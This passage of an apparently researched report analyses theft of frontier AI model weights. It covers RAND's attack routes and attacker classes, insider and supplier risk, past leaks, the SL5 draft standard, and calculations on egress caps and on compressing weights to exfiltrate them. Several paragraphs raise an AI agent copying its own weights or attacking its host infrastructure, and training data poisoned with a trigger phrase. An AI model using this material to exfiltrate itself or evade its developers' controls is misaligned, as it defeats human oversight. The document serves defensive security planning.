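If open models trail a released chatbot by three months, the lag Raschka gives, and a thief spends one month setting up servers and removing the refusals, the stolen weights offer an advantage for two months. Banerjee mentions that other states might pay more than $100 million for stolen frontier weights, but doubts they are worth that much. At $100 million, the chatbot's advantage over a free open model would have to be worth $50 million a month. It is hard to see why a government would pay this for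 a slightly better assistant, especially one it could also use through false accounts. For released chatbots, then, the objection to worrying about theft seems correct.

An unreleased model that speeds up AI research is a different matter. Suppose that it is seven months ahead, as estimated above, and that the thief needs two months to connect it to its own tools and training software. Five months remain. If the state's existing models make its researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the stolen one makes them twice as fast, each month of use adds half a month of research:

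(2 − 1.5) × (7 − 2) = 2.5 months.

Banerjee imagines a future model that speeds up research five times. With the other figures unchanged, the gain would be

(5 − 1.5) × (7 − 2) = 17.5 months.

In theory, that is enough to change which country is ahead, and Banerjee thinks such a theft would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. But the larger figure may overstate the rival's advantage. Experiments take up chips, which limits any speed-up, to 2.5 times in the earlier example. The victim would also be speeding up, since it has the same model, had it first, and usually has more chips to run it on. The theft would let the rival stay closer behind, which is valuable, but less so than overtaking.

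The result also depends heavily on d. If the stolen file is a base model and the thief needs six months of post-training to turn it into an agent, the 2.5 months falls to half a month.

### Months in hacking

The formula treats every month as equally valuable, which is wrong for hacking. A software flaw that nobody else knows about can be very valuable on the first day and almost worthless once everyone has installed the fix.

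When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code some time before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested what an attacker could do in that window. They gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which identified the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. A user only had to load a web page for an attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

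This is evidence that even a few weeks matter. It is also evidence that theft would add little, because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that Z.ai published in August, so nobody now needs to steal anything to carry out this attack. But a state that had stolen the weights of Mythos Preview in April could probably have started months earlier.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, they write, GLM-5.3 could also build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The head start was short, but for a spy agency, gaining access to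 a few important networks during that time could justify the theft, even if the model was ordinary by the autumn.

### Chips

The main reply to all this is that a rival short of chips gains little from more weights. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A stolen model does not change these shares. If China's laboratories have to divide a seventh of the computing power between training, experiments and serving customers, then every chip that runs a stolen research model is a chip taken from something else. The speed-up of two in the example above might then be 1.6, and the gain from the theft would fall from 2.5 months to

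(1.6 − 1.5) × (7 − 2) = 0.5 months.

The shares can change. Just Security cites a senior US official who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and notes that Chinese laboratories also use data centres in other countries. In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. These developments do not come close to removing a sevenfold difference.

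But a shortage of chips is also a reason to steal, because somebody else has already done the training. DeepSeek's V3-Base took 2.78 million chip-hours to pretrain. On 16 such chips, that would be

2,780,000 / 16 ≈ 174,000 hours,

or almost 20 years. Yet 16 modern chips are enough to run a model of a trillion parameters, as the previous section calculated. The fewer chips a state has, the less able it is to train such a model itself, and the more a theft saves it.

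Whether the saving is useful depends on the task. A shortage of chips restricts automated research far more than hacking or codebreaking, so a state with few chips has a better reason to steal a model for espionage than for a race to build the next one.

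## How could weights be stolen or leaked, and has it happened?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is the most detailed public analysis of how a state might steal a model's weights. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. The report lists 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other computer systems.

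### The 38 routes

Four of the nine categories are familiar from ordinary computer security. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, obtain an employee's password or other credentials, break the system that controls who can open which files, or bypass that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the file.

A fifth category covers attacks on AI software and the models themselves. RAND includes attempts to reconstruct the original weights from a model's answers. It also includes distillation, although that gives the attacker a different set of weights. The remaining four categories are closer to traditional espionage: eavesdropping on networks and equipment, entering buildings, compromising suppliers, and recruiting, blackmailing or planting employees.

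A theft would usually combine several routes, because getting into the company's network, reaching the weights and sending out a file of several terabytes are separate problems. Strong protection against one kind of attack does little against the others. Nevo, who led the study, told Rodriguez and Harris that security is roughly as strong as its weakest point, so the route the company defends worst needs the most attention.

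### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | 1 | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 | Months | Up to $1 million | Large criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
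| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations |

Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a criminal group but starts with access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped the two together because defending against either costs about the same.

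OC4 and OC5 operations differ mostly in how high a priority the target is. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. The danger to a laboratory therefore depends on how badly a government wants its model, and that can change quickly when a new model proves useful for espionage.

For each route, RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed. A score of 1 means up to 20%, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80%. Some examples:

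| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent on the staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
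| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Of the 38 routes, 20 score a 5 for OC5, and none scores a 5 for amateurs. Nine routes score a 1 for every class below OC4 but higher for at least one of the two state classes, OC4 and OC5. A company that has kept out criminals for years may therefore have no practice against some of the methods a state would use.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores are easy to misread as the chance of stealing the weights. RAND's experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection, and they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Suppose that a theft takes three independent steps and each has a 70% chance of success. The whole operation then succeeds with probability

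0.7³ ≈ 34%.

But a state can try more than once. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.34)⁵ ≈ 87%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders. Still, the example shows why a developer can't take much comfort in knowing that any one operation would probably fail.

The estimates are also least certain for attacks by states, where they matter most. RAND found that the experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but much less about states. According to Nevo, some thought that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought that no physically possible defense would. Nevo thinks that known attacks refute the first view and that the second is somewhat overstated, because countries are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

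RAND's 2024 scores for weaker attackers are probably out of date. RAND gave amateurs only a 20–40% chance of exploiting a flaw that had been reported but not fully fixed. The Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI, described in the previous section, produced working attacks from newly published fixes for about $1,000 each, which is the whole budget of an OC1 operation. The experimenters had expertise that most amateurs lack, but an open-weight model can now give an attacker some of the skill that used to separate one class of attacker from the next. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, so it is unclear which side gains more.

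### Insiders

The experts came closest to agreement on the danger from insiders. An outsider has to get past a company's defences and then find the weights, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that an employee already has valid credentials and knows the systems. A state can bribe or blackmail an employee, or have its own agent apply for a job. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points to North Koreans who obtained remote jobs at foreign companies.

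Nevo has a simple calculation to show why access should be rare. Suppose a chief executive is 98% sure of each of 50 employees who can read the weights. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%,

which leaves a chance of almost two thirds that somebody leaks the file.

The 2% is probably too pessimistic, because people can be unable to vouch for a colleague without thinking there is a one-in-fifty chance that he is a thief. If the true risk were 0.1% per person, the probability of a leak would be about 5% with 50 people, but with 1,000 people it would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, about the same as in Nevo's example. Vetting reduces the risk per person, but giving more people access can easily cancel that improvement.

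*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that unreleased models increase the damage a malicious insider can do and are themselves valuable targets for theft. A researcher with access to a strong internal model could use it to help plan that model's theft.

The insider could also be the model itself. Laboratories now give AI agents access to code and computers that they once gave only to employees. Gekker and colleagues recommend studying how an advanced model might attack the infrastructure it runs on. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the Hugging Face incident. That incident was not a theft of weights, but an agent that can break into an outside company might also be able to copy its own weights, either by choice or because someone manipulated it.

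### Suppliers

Hackers can steal weights through a developer's suppliers even if the developer guards its own staff and buildings. The best-known supply-chain attack started in 2019 with SolarWinds, whose software many organisations used to manage their networks. Hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a routine update. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further break-ins, each run by a human operator. The targets included Microsoft and several US government departments. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had undetected access for about 14 months.

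RAND scores attacks through equipment, services and outside code at 4 for criminal groups and 5 for both classes of state attacker. AI companies are probably more exposed than most, because they rely on a lot of new, hastily written software. Nevo described AI infrastructure as "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. For instance, the low-level software on AI chips usually goes unaudited, and the documentation for some widely used tools warns against running them where security matters.

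Developers also rely on outsiders. Contractors test and rate models, and cloud companies may own the computers that run them. Contractors usually only need to use a model, so they should never be able to copy its weights, but a mistake by a contractor or cloud company can still undo the developer's precautions.

### Why the file is hard to lock away

Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip can't run a model while its weights are encrypted. They have to be decrypted in or near the chips each time the model runs, and a commercial model runs day and night. An attacker who controls the machine while the weights are decrypted may not need to break the encryption.

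Confidential computing uses hardware features that keep data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the processor. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked its use for weights and other sensitive components fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. The paper discloses that some contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories and could profit from the study's recommendations.

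There are also many copies. At 16 chips per copy, the figure used earlier for a trillion-parameter model, a service with 100,000 chips would hold

100,000 / 16 = 6,250 copies.

Most of these copies would be on similar machines with similar protection, so they are not 6,250 separate weaknesses. But a laboratory also has saved checkpoints, backups and experimental versions, and researchers need to work with some of them before anyone has decided how dangerous the new model is. An early copy in a research system may be the easiest to steal.

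In other ways, weights are easier to protect than a laboratory's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, lists 44 routes for stealing research ideas and notes that people can pass on some ideas in a short conversation or read them off a screen. The ideas are also spread across code, documents and people's memories. By contrast, most people who work with a model never need to read the weights file directly.

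### What has got out

Five incidents appear often in discussions of weight theft, but only two of them involved weights.

| When | Company | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Trade secrets about AI computing systems | An employee took them |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details of its technology from staff discussions | A hacker got into an internal forum |
| March 2023 | Meta | Weights of LLaMA | Someone with access posted them |
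| January 2024 | Mistral | Weights of a model known as Miqu | A customer's employee posted them |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Mythos Preview, but no known copy of the weights | Unauthorised users got in through a supplier |

LLaMA was at or near the frontier when its weights appeared online, but Nevo didn't consider the leak a major security event. According to Nevo, Meta had been sending the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* notes that Meta later released the weights of newer Llama models itself.

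Mistral, a French company that publishes its smaller models and charges for its larger ones, had also shared the leaked model fairly freely with customers. Its chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of one customer. He joked on the page where the weights had appeared that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. These leaks show that one person with a copy can make a model public for good, but they are weak evidence about whether an outsider could steal weights from a company trying hard to protect them.

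Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential files between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models, and were not model weights. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury later convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty*. Economic espionage, unlike ordinary trade secret theft, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The conviction is good evidence that an insider at a leading AI company can take valuable files for almost a year, but not that he could have taken a model.

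The New York Times reported an intrusion at OpenAI in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. A hacker had entered an online forum where employees discussed their work and taken details about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

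### The Mythos access case

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen.

Bloomberg reported that a group of users guessed where to find Anthropic's model Mythos, helped by information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup (summarised in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). One of the users worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks.

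"Leaked" in that headline is misleading, because nothing in the reports suggests the group obtained the weights. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. A spokesperson quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* said none of Anthropic's own systems were affected, and Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that the company had no evidence the breach had spread beyond the supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the breach may have exposed other unreleased or proprietary Anthropic models. Even if it did, the users may have been able to query those models but not copy them.

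Anthropic itself made the reassuring statements while it was still investigating. But they are consistent with the August disclosure described earlier that contractors had run Mythos Preview with an improperly obtained API key, which was very probably the same incident.

The incident is still worrying because a few hobbyists got around the access controls on a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider. David Lindner, the security chief of another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez, without giving evidence, that if a random online group had got in, the model had "already been breached by China". A competent spy agency could probably also have obtained unauthorised use of the model, but taking the weights would have meant getting past different and presumably stronger defences.

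### Accusations since December 2025

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though there had been other breaches at companies that develop AI, such as the one that exposed Microsoft emails. In both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, the person who posted the weights had received them from the company or one of its customers, so these leaks don't contradict that finding.

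The main accusations of 2026 don't change the finding. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the warning three US security agencies issued in September concerned distillation. The agencies are well placed to know about a stolen model, but they might keep it secret to protect their sources, so weight theft could have happened even though the public warning doesn't mention it.

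### What silence can show

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not know about the theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by the more persistent kinds of attacker go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Companies that do notice a theft or leak may prefer not to disclose it. None of the five incidents above first became public through a company announcement. The leaked weights appeared online, prosecutors charged Ding, and journalists reported the other two. Anthropic later published details of the misuse on its contractor platforms, so companies sometimes volunteer bad news, but outsiders cannot tell how much they withhold.

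How much the silence proves depends on how likely a theft would be to come out. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, and thinks that only 10% of such thefts would be public by now. After hearing of none, the estimate should fall to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%,

which is hardly a change. If 80% of thefts would be public, it should fall to

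(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

RAND's interviews suggest that the first calculation is closer to the truth for quiet thefts by capable states. Public leaks are different because almost everyone would hear about one. No leak is known from the companies with the strongest closed models, which is real evidence that they have kept their weights off the internet but very weak evidence that no foreign government has a copy.

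The distillation campaigns also provide some evidence that the Chinese companies behind them had no stolen copy of the models they were distilling. If they had already had Claude's weights, they would have had little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts and put up with its classifiers and hidden reasoning. They might still have wanted answers computed on somebody else's chips, but their effort to reconstruct Claude's reasoning suggests that they couldn't read it directly. The campaigns are much weaker evidence about intelligence agencies, which could use a stolen model for their own work without sharing it with a commercial laboratory. Agencies would have good reason not to share it, because each additional person who knew about the copy would make it harder to keep secret.

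## What would it take to keep weights from a determined state?

RAND defined five classes of attacker and five grades of defence, the Security Levels SL1 to SL5, each of which adds measures to the level below. A developer at SL3 should be able to keep out attackers of class OC3, such as a criminal group or a disgruntled employee. A developer at SL5 should have a reasonable chance against a leading state that has made the theft a top priority.

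| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added | RAND in 2024 on reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates, a professional data centre | Existing products and stricter settings are enough |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; logs of all sensitive actions; outside security reviews | Mostly known best practice, applied everywhere without gaps |
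| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; 2 independent layers of security | Markedly more cost and effort than SL2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing; 4 independent layers | Significant losses of productivity; perhaps a different layout for data centres |
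| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; mathematical proofs that key hardware works as designed; 8 independent layers | Not possible at the time; some measures could take years and would probably need government help |

The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5, because a state may know of many flaws that nobody else has found. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer. The chance of getting through all of them is then

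- 0.5² = 25% at SL3;
- 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% at SL4;
- 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4% at SL5.

These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but real layers often don't. An employee with the right permissions might get past several at once, and an attacker who found a forgotten second copy of the weights could bypass them all.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lower security levels, SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the higher ones, especially about measures that would slow down research. Some thought securing the weights required cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed sharply about limiting how much data a system holding the weights may send out. Some considered these limits extremely useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate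 work.

RAND advised developers to get each security level working well before paying for the next, except for measures that take too long to leave until later. A company can change its password rules in a week, but a shielded data centre takes longer to build.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group co-led by the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), has been working on those slow measures since March 2025. Its planned output includes a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the standard, version 0.1, released in March 2026. It draws on input from about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from leading AI laboratories. The acknowledgements include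 OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

The task force wants laboratories to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures that many organisations already use.

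The assumed attacker is in RAND's class OC5, which means about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. They can also use access their state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. It would earn less of its money from selling access to its best model and more from using the model internally, so it could afford to cut that model off from the outside world.

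### The isolated network and the weight enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still join several sites, such as an office in San Francisco and a distant data centre, over encrypted lines. Traffic on each line passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it.

The weight enclaves are inside this network and contain the only machines that may access the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and researching its internal workings all happen there. Staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters an enclave. Nobody may write and run code there on the spot.

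Research involves a lot of half-finished code, but much of it doesn't need the weights. Suppose the model proposes a better training method and writes a program to test it on a small neural network. The model runs in the enclave, while its program runs on a confined machine elsewhere in the SL5 network. Researchers can try untested code there without giving it direct access to the weights.

An enclave has to fit inside one building, and two enclaves may not connect directly. If staff need to move a large file between them, they have to carry it on an encrypted drive. This is faster than it sounds. A courier who delivers 2 terabytes in a day moves data at an average of

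16,000,000,000,000 bits / 86,400 seconds ≈ 185 million bits per second.

Training a model across several data centres normally requires the sites to exchange updates continuously. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make such training infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates on storage drives once a day.

### Chips and buildings

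Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so the draft proposes isolating each AI chip from the rest of its computer. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts everything again before the rest of the computer can read it. An attacker who controls the host computer still can't read the chip's memory. The chips also encrypt what they send each other, run only signed code and resist physical tampering, if necessary by erasing their secrets.

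Chips on the market in March 2026 did not do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a protected area of the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chip makers didn't claim to protect against physical attacks. Designs at the time also lacked a defence against an attacker who combines several approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. Chip makers have to build such features in before production starts, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to ask years ahead.

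For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden, and so are windows unless a safety code requires them. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind a colleague.

Computers also give off faint radio signals, which a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into data. The building blocks these signals, and the racks in the weight enclaves get their own shielding of 100 decibels. Each 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so the rack shielding weakens it by a factor of

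10^(100/10) = 10 billion.

### Two-person rules and vetting

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need two people's approval, including at least one from the top level.

Nevo's example from the previous section shows how much this could help. With 50 trusted people and a 2% risk that any one of them is a thief, the chance of at least one thief is about 64%. But one thief can't act alone under a two-person rule, and the chance of at least two thieves is

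1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ ≈ 26%.

If only ten people have access, the chance of at least two thieves falls to about 1.6%. The two measures therefore work much better together than separately. But the calculation treats the thieves as independent, and a state that had recruited one employee would look for a second. One employee might also trick an honest colleague into giving approval.

Vetting aims to reduce the risk each employee poses. Staff fill in a private version of the long questionnaire used for US security clearances, and the company also interviews those at higher levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People with more access also accept more restrictions, such as reporting foreign contacts and travel. However, a company can consult only the records that private employers may lawfully use,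 and an intelligence service can prepare a planted agent's background to pass those checks.

### Suppliers and incoming data

A laboratory following the draft keeps a list of its suppliers and looks into those companies' suppliers too. It tests a sample of new AI chips to confirm their security features work, and uses methods such as X-rays to inspect critical hardware for counterfeits and tampering. Where it can, it buys from several manufacturers, so that an attacker who compromises one doesn't automatically reach everything.

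Training data is also part of the supply chain. An attacker could plant text on the web that teaches a model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears, and a model with access to sensitive research could then do a lot of damage. All outside data therefore goes first to a separate staging area, where software screens it and people review what it flags.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker, and that solving this problem will require research breakthroughs. This weakness matters more for sabotage than for theft, because to steal the weights, a corrupted model inside an enclave would still have to get them out.

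They are also unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough without the government's help. In an earlier talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) argued that the government's methods would not fit the industry either. She considered security clearances too slow and pointed out that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. She also argued that extreme secrecy between teams would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert.

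The task force also doesn't know whether two encryption devices are enough to protect a long-distance line from a leading state, or whether suitable chips will arrive in time. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open how much such a certificate is worth compared with a government one. The task force had not yet worked out how far companies may monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Measures specifically against a model that tries to steal its own weights are left for a later version, although many of the defences against spies would also hinder it.

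The timetable may be the most serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated AI researchers by 2028, while their own target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, the model they most want to protect could exist before SL5 is ready.

Few people expect to make the process much faster. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, reaching SL5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposed starting with small sites that run models but don't pretrain them. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model found after training to be too dangerous for an ordinary data centre. He expected full-scale facilities to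 cost tens of billions of dollars.

### The egress limit

One measure in the draft is meant to work even if an intruder has got past all the others. A hardware device at the edge of each weight enclave limits how much data can leave per second. Even an attacker who controls every computer inside can't send data out faster than the device allows, so stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take a long time.

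The time a thief needs is

T = S × f / R,

where S is the size of the file in bits, f is the fraction of it that remains after compression, and R is the outbound rate in bits per second. A 2-terabyte file has 16 trillion bits. At a rate of 1 megabit (one million bits) per second, without compression, sending it takes

16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days.

If the thief first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size, the transfer takes one million seconds, or about 12 days.

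A longer transfer gives the defenders more time to notice. If they have a chance p of detecting the thief on any given day, the thief stays unseen for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. For p = 1%, this is

- 0.99¹⁸⁵ ≈ 16% without compression;
- 0.99¹² ≈ 89% with 16-fold compression.

Compression therefore turns a probable failure into a probable success. To counter it, the defender can lower the cap. For the compressed file to take a year, the rate has to be

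1,000,000,000,000 bits / 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 32,000 bits per second,

or 32 kilobits, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem in the 1990s. The thief's chance of staying unseen for that year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 3%.

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If the defenders had only a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief would have a 69% chance of staying unseen for the year. A slow leak is also harder to spot than a fast one, so a lower cap may reduce p. Even then, the cap helps because it delays the theft. The earlier estimate was that an unreleased model is about seven months ahead of open ones, so a thief who needs a year to copy it will probably get a model that anyone can already match with an open one.

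The calculation assumes a single exit. If a developer has ten enclaves, each holding a copy and each capped at 32 kilobits per second, an intruder in all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about five weeks. So the developer should set one cap on the combined outbound traffic from all copies. A cap also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is one reason the draft combines it with guarded doors and two-person rules.

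Thiergart and colleagues let each developer set the cap based on the size of the model and the expected attacker. They list the right threshold among their open questions.

### How small can a thief make the file?

How far a thief can compress model weights depends on how much damage the thief will tolerate. The usual rounding to 8 or 4 bits has to leave a model that still runs fast, but a thief can accept a version that is slow to unpack and needs repair afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a thief could compress the weights under these looser requirements.

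Researchers compressed two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, restored them to full size and then trained them further to repair the damage. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | None | 56.5% |
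| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The paper's main result is the smaller model at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The model's score fell by only 1.6 points. Any state could afford the repair, which took one billion tokens, about a seven-thousandth of the text in the model's original training.

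The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits per parameter, it lost almost half of its advantage over random guessing. A thief wants the abilities of the original model, so the compressed version should be judged against the original's score of 70.5%. The new method looks very good in the paper's comparison with an existing compression method, but that method's version scored only 34.0%. The larger model also received only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth as much as the smaller one, so comparing the two isn't quite fair. With more repair, it would probably have recovered further.

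Even in the headline result, compression did some damage. The smaller model was noticeably worse at predicting web text, typically giving the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. This may not show up on a multiple-choice test, but it could affect long tasks. If compression lowered an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 98%, its chance of finishing 50 steps without an error would drop from 61% (0.99⁵⁰) to 36% (0.98⁵⁰).

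Brown and colleagues also suggest that large models may be easier to compress, and mention a possible 160-fold reduction for Llama-3-70B. They based this figure only on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, and did not run full tests of what the restored model could do. A small average error in the weights is encouraging for a thief, but it doesn't establish that the model still works.

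For a 2-terabyte file, the range of possibilities looks like this:

| Compression | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of staying unseen at 1% per day | Time at 32 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 days | 16% | 16 years |
| 4-fold | 46 days | 63% | 4 years |
| 16-fold | 12 days | 89% | 1 year |
| 160-fold | 1.2 days | 99% | 5 weeks |

These ratios apply to weights stored at 16 bits per parameter. If a developer already stores its model at 4 bits, the file is a quarter of the size, and a thief can't compress it by another factor of 16 without losing more quality than they would with the 16-bit version.

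The 4-fold row is close to ordinary engineering practice, and the 160-fold row is speculation. A cautious developer should plan for roughly the 16-fold row, because the developer can't improve the cap after a theft, while a thief can spend years repairing the stolen file. Brown and colleagues leave some of the thief's difficulties out of their model. Compressing the weights takes computing power on the victim's own machines, which might give the thief away.

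### A sealed laboratory or a public service

A cap works only if the legitimate output is much smaller than the weights. Text is compact. At three quarters of a word per token and six characters per word, a token takes up about 36 bits, so 32 kilobits per second can carry

32,000 / 36 ≈ 890 tokens per second.

This comes to about 58 million words a day, far more than a research team could read.

A service for the public sends out vastly more. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. The service then sends

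100,000,000 × 240,000 bits = 24 trillion bits a day,

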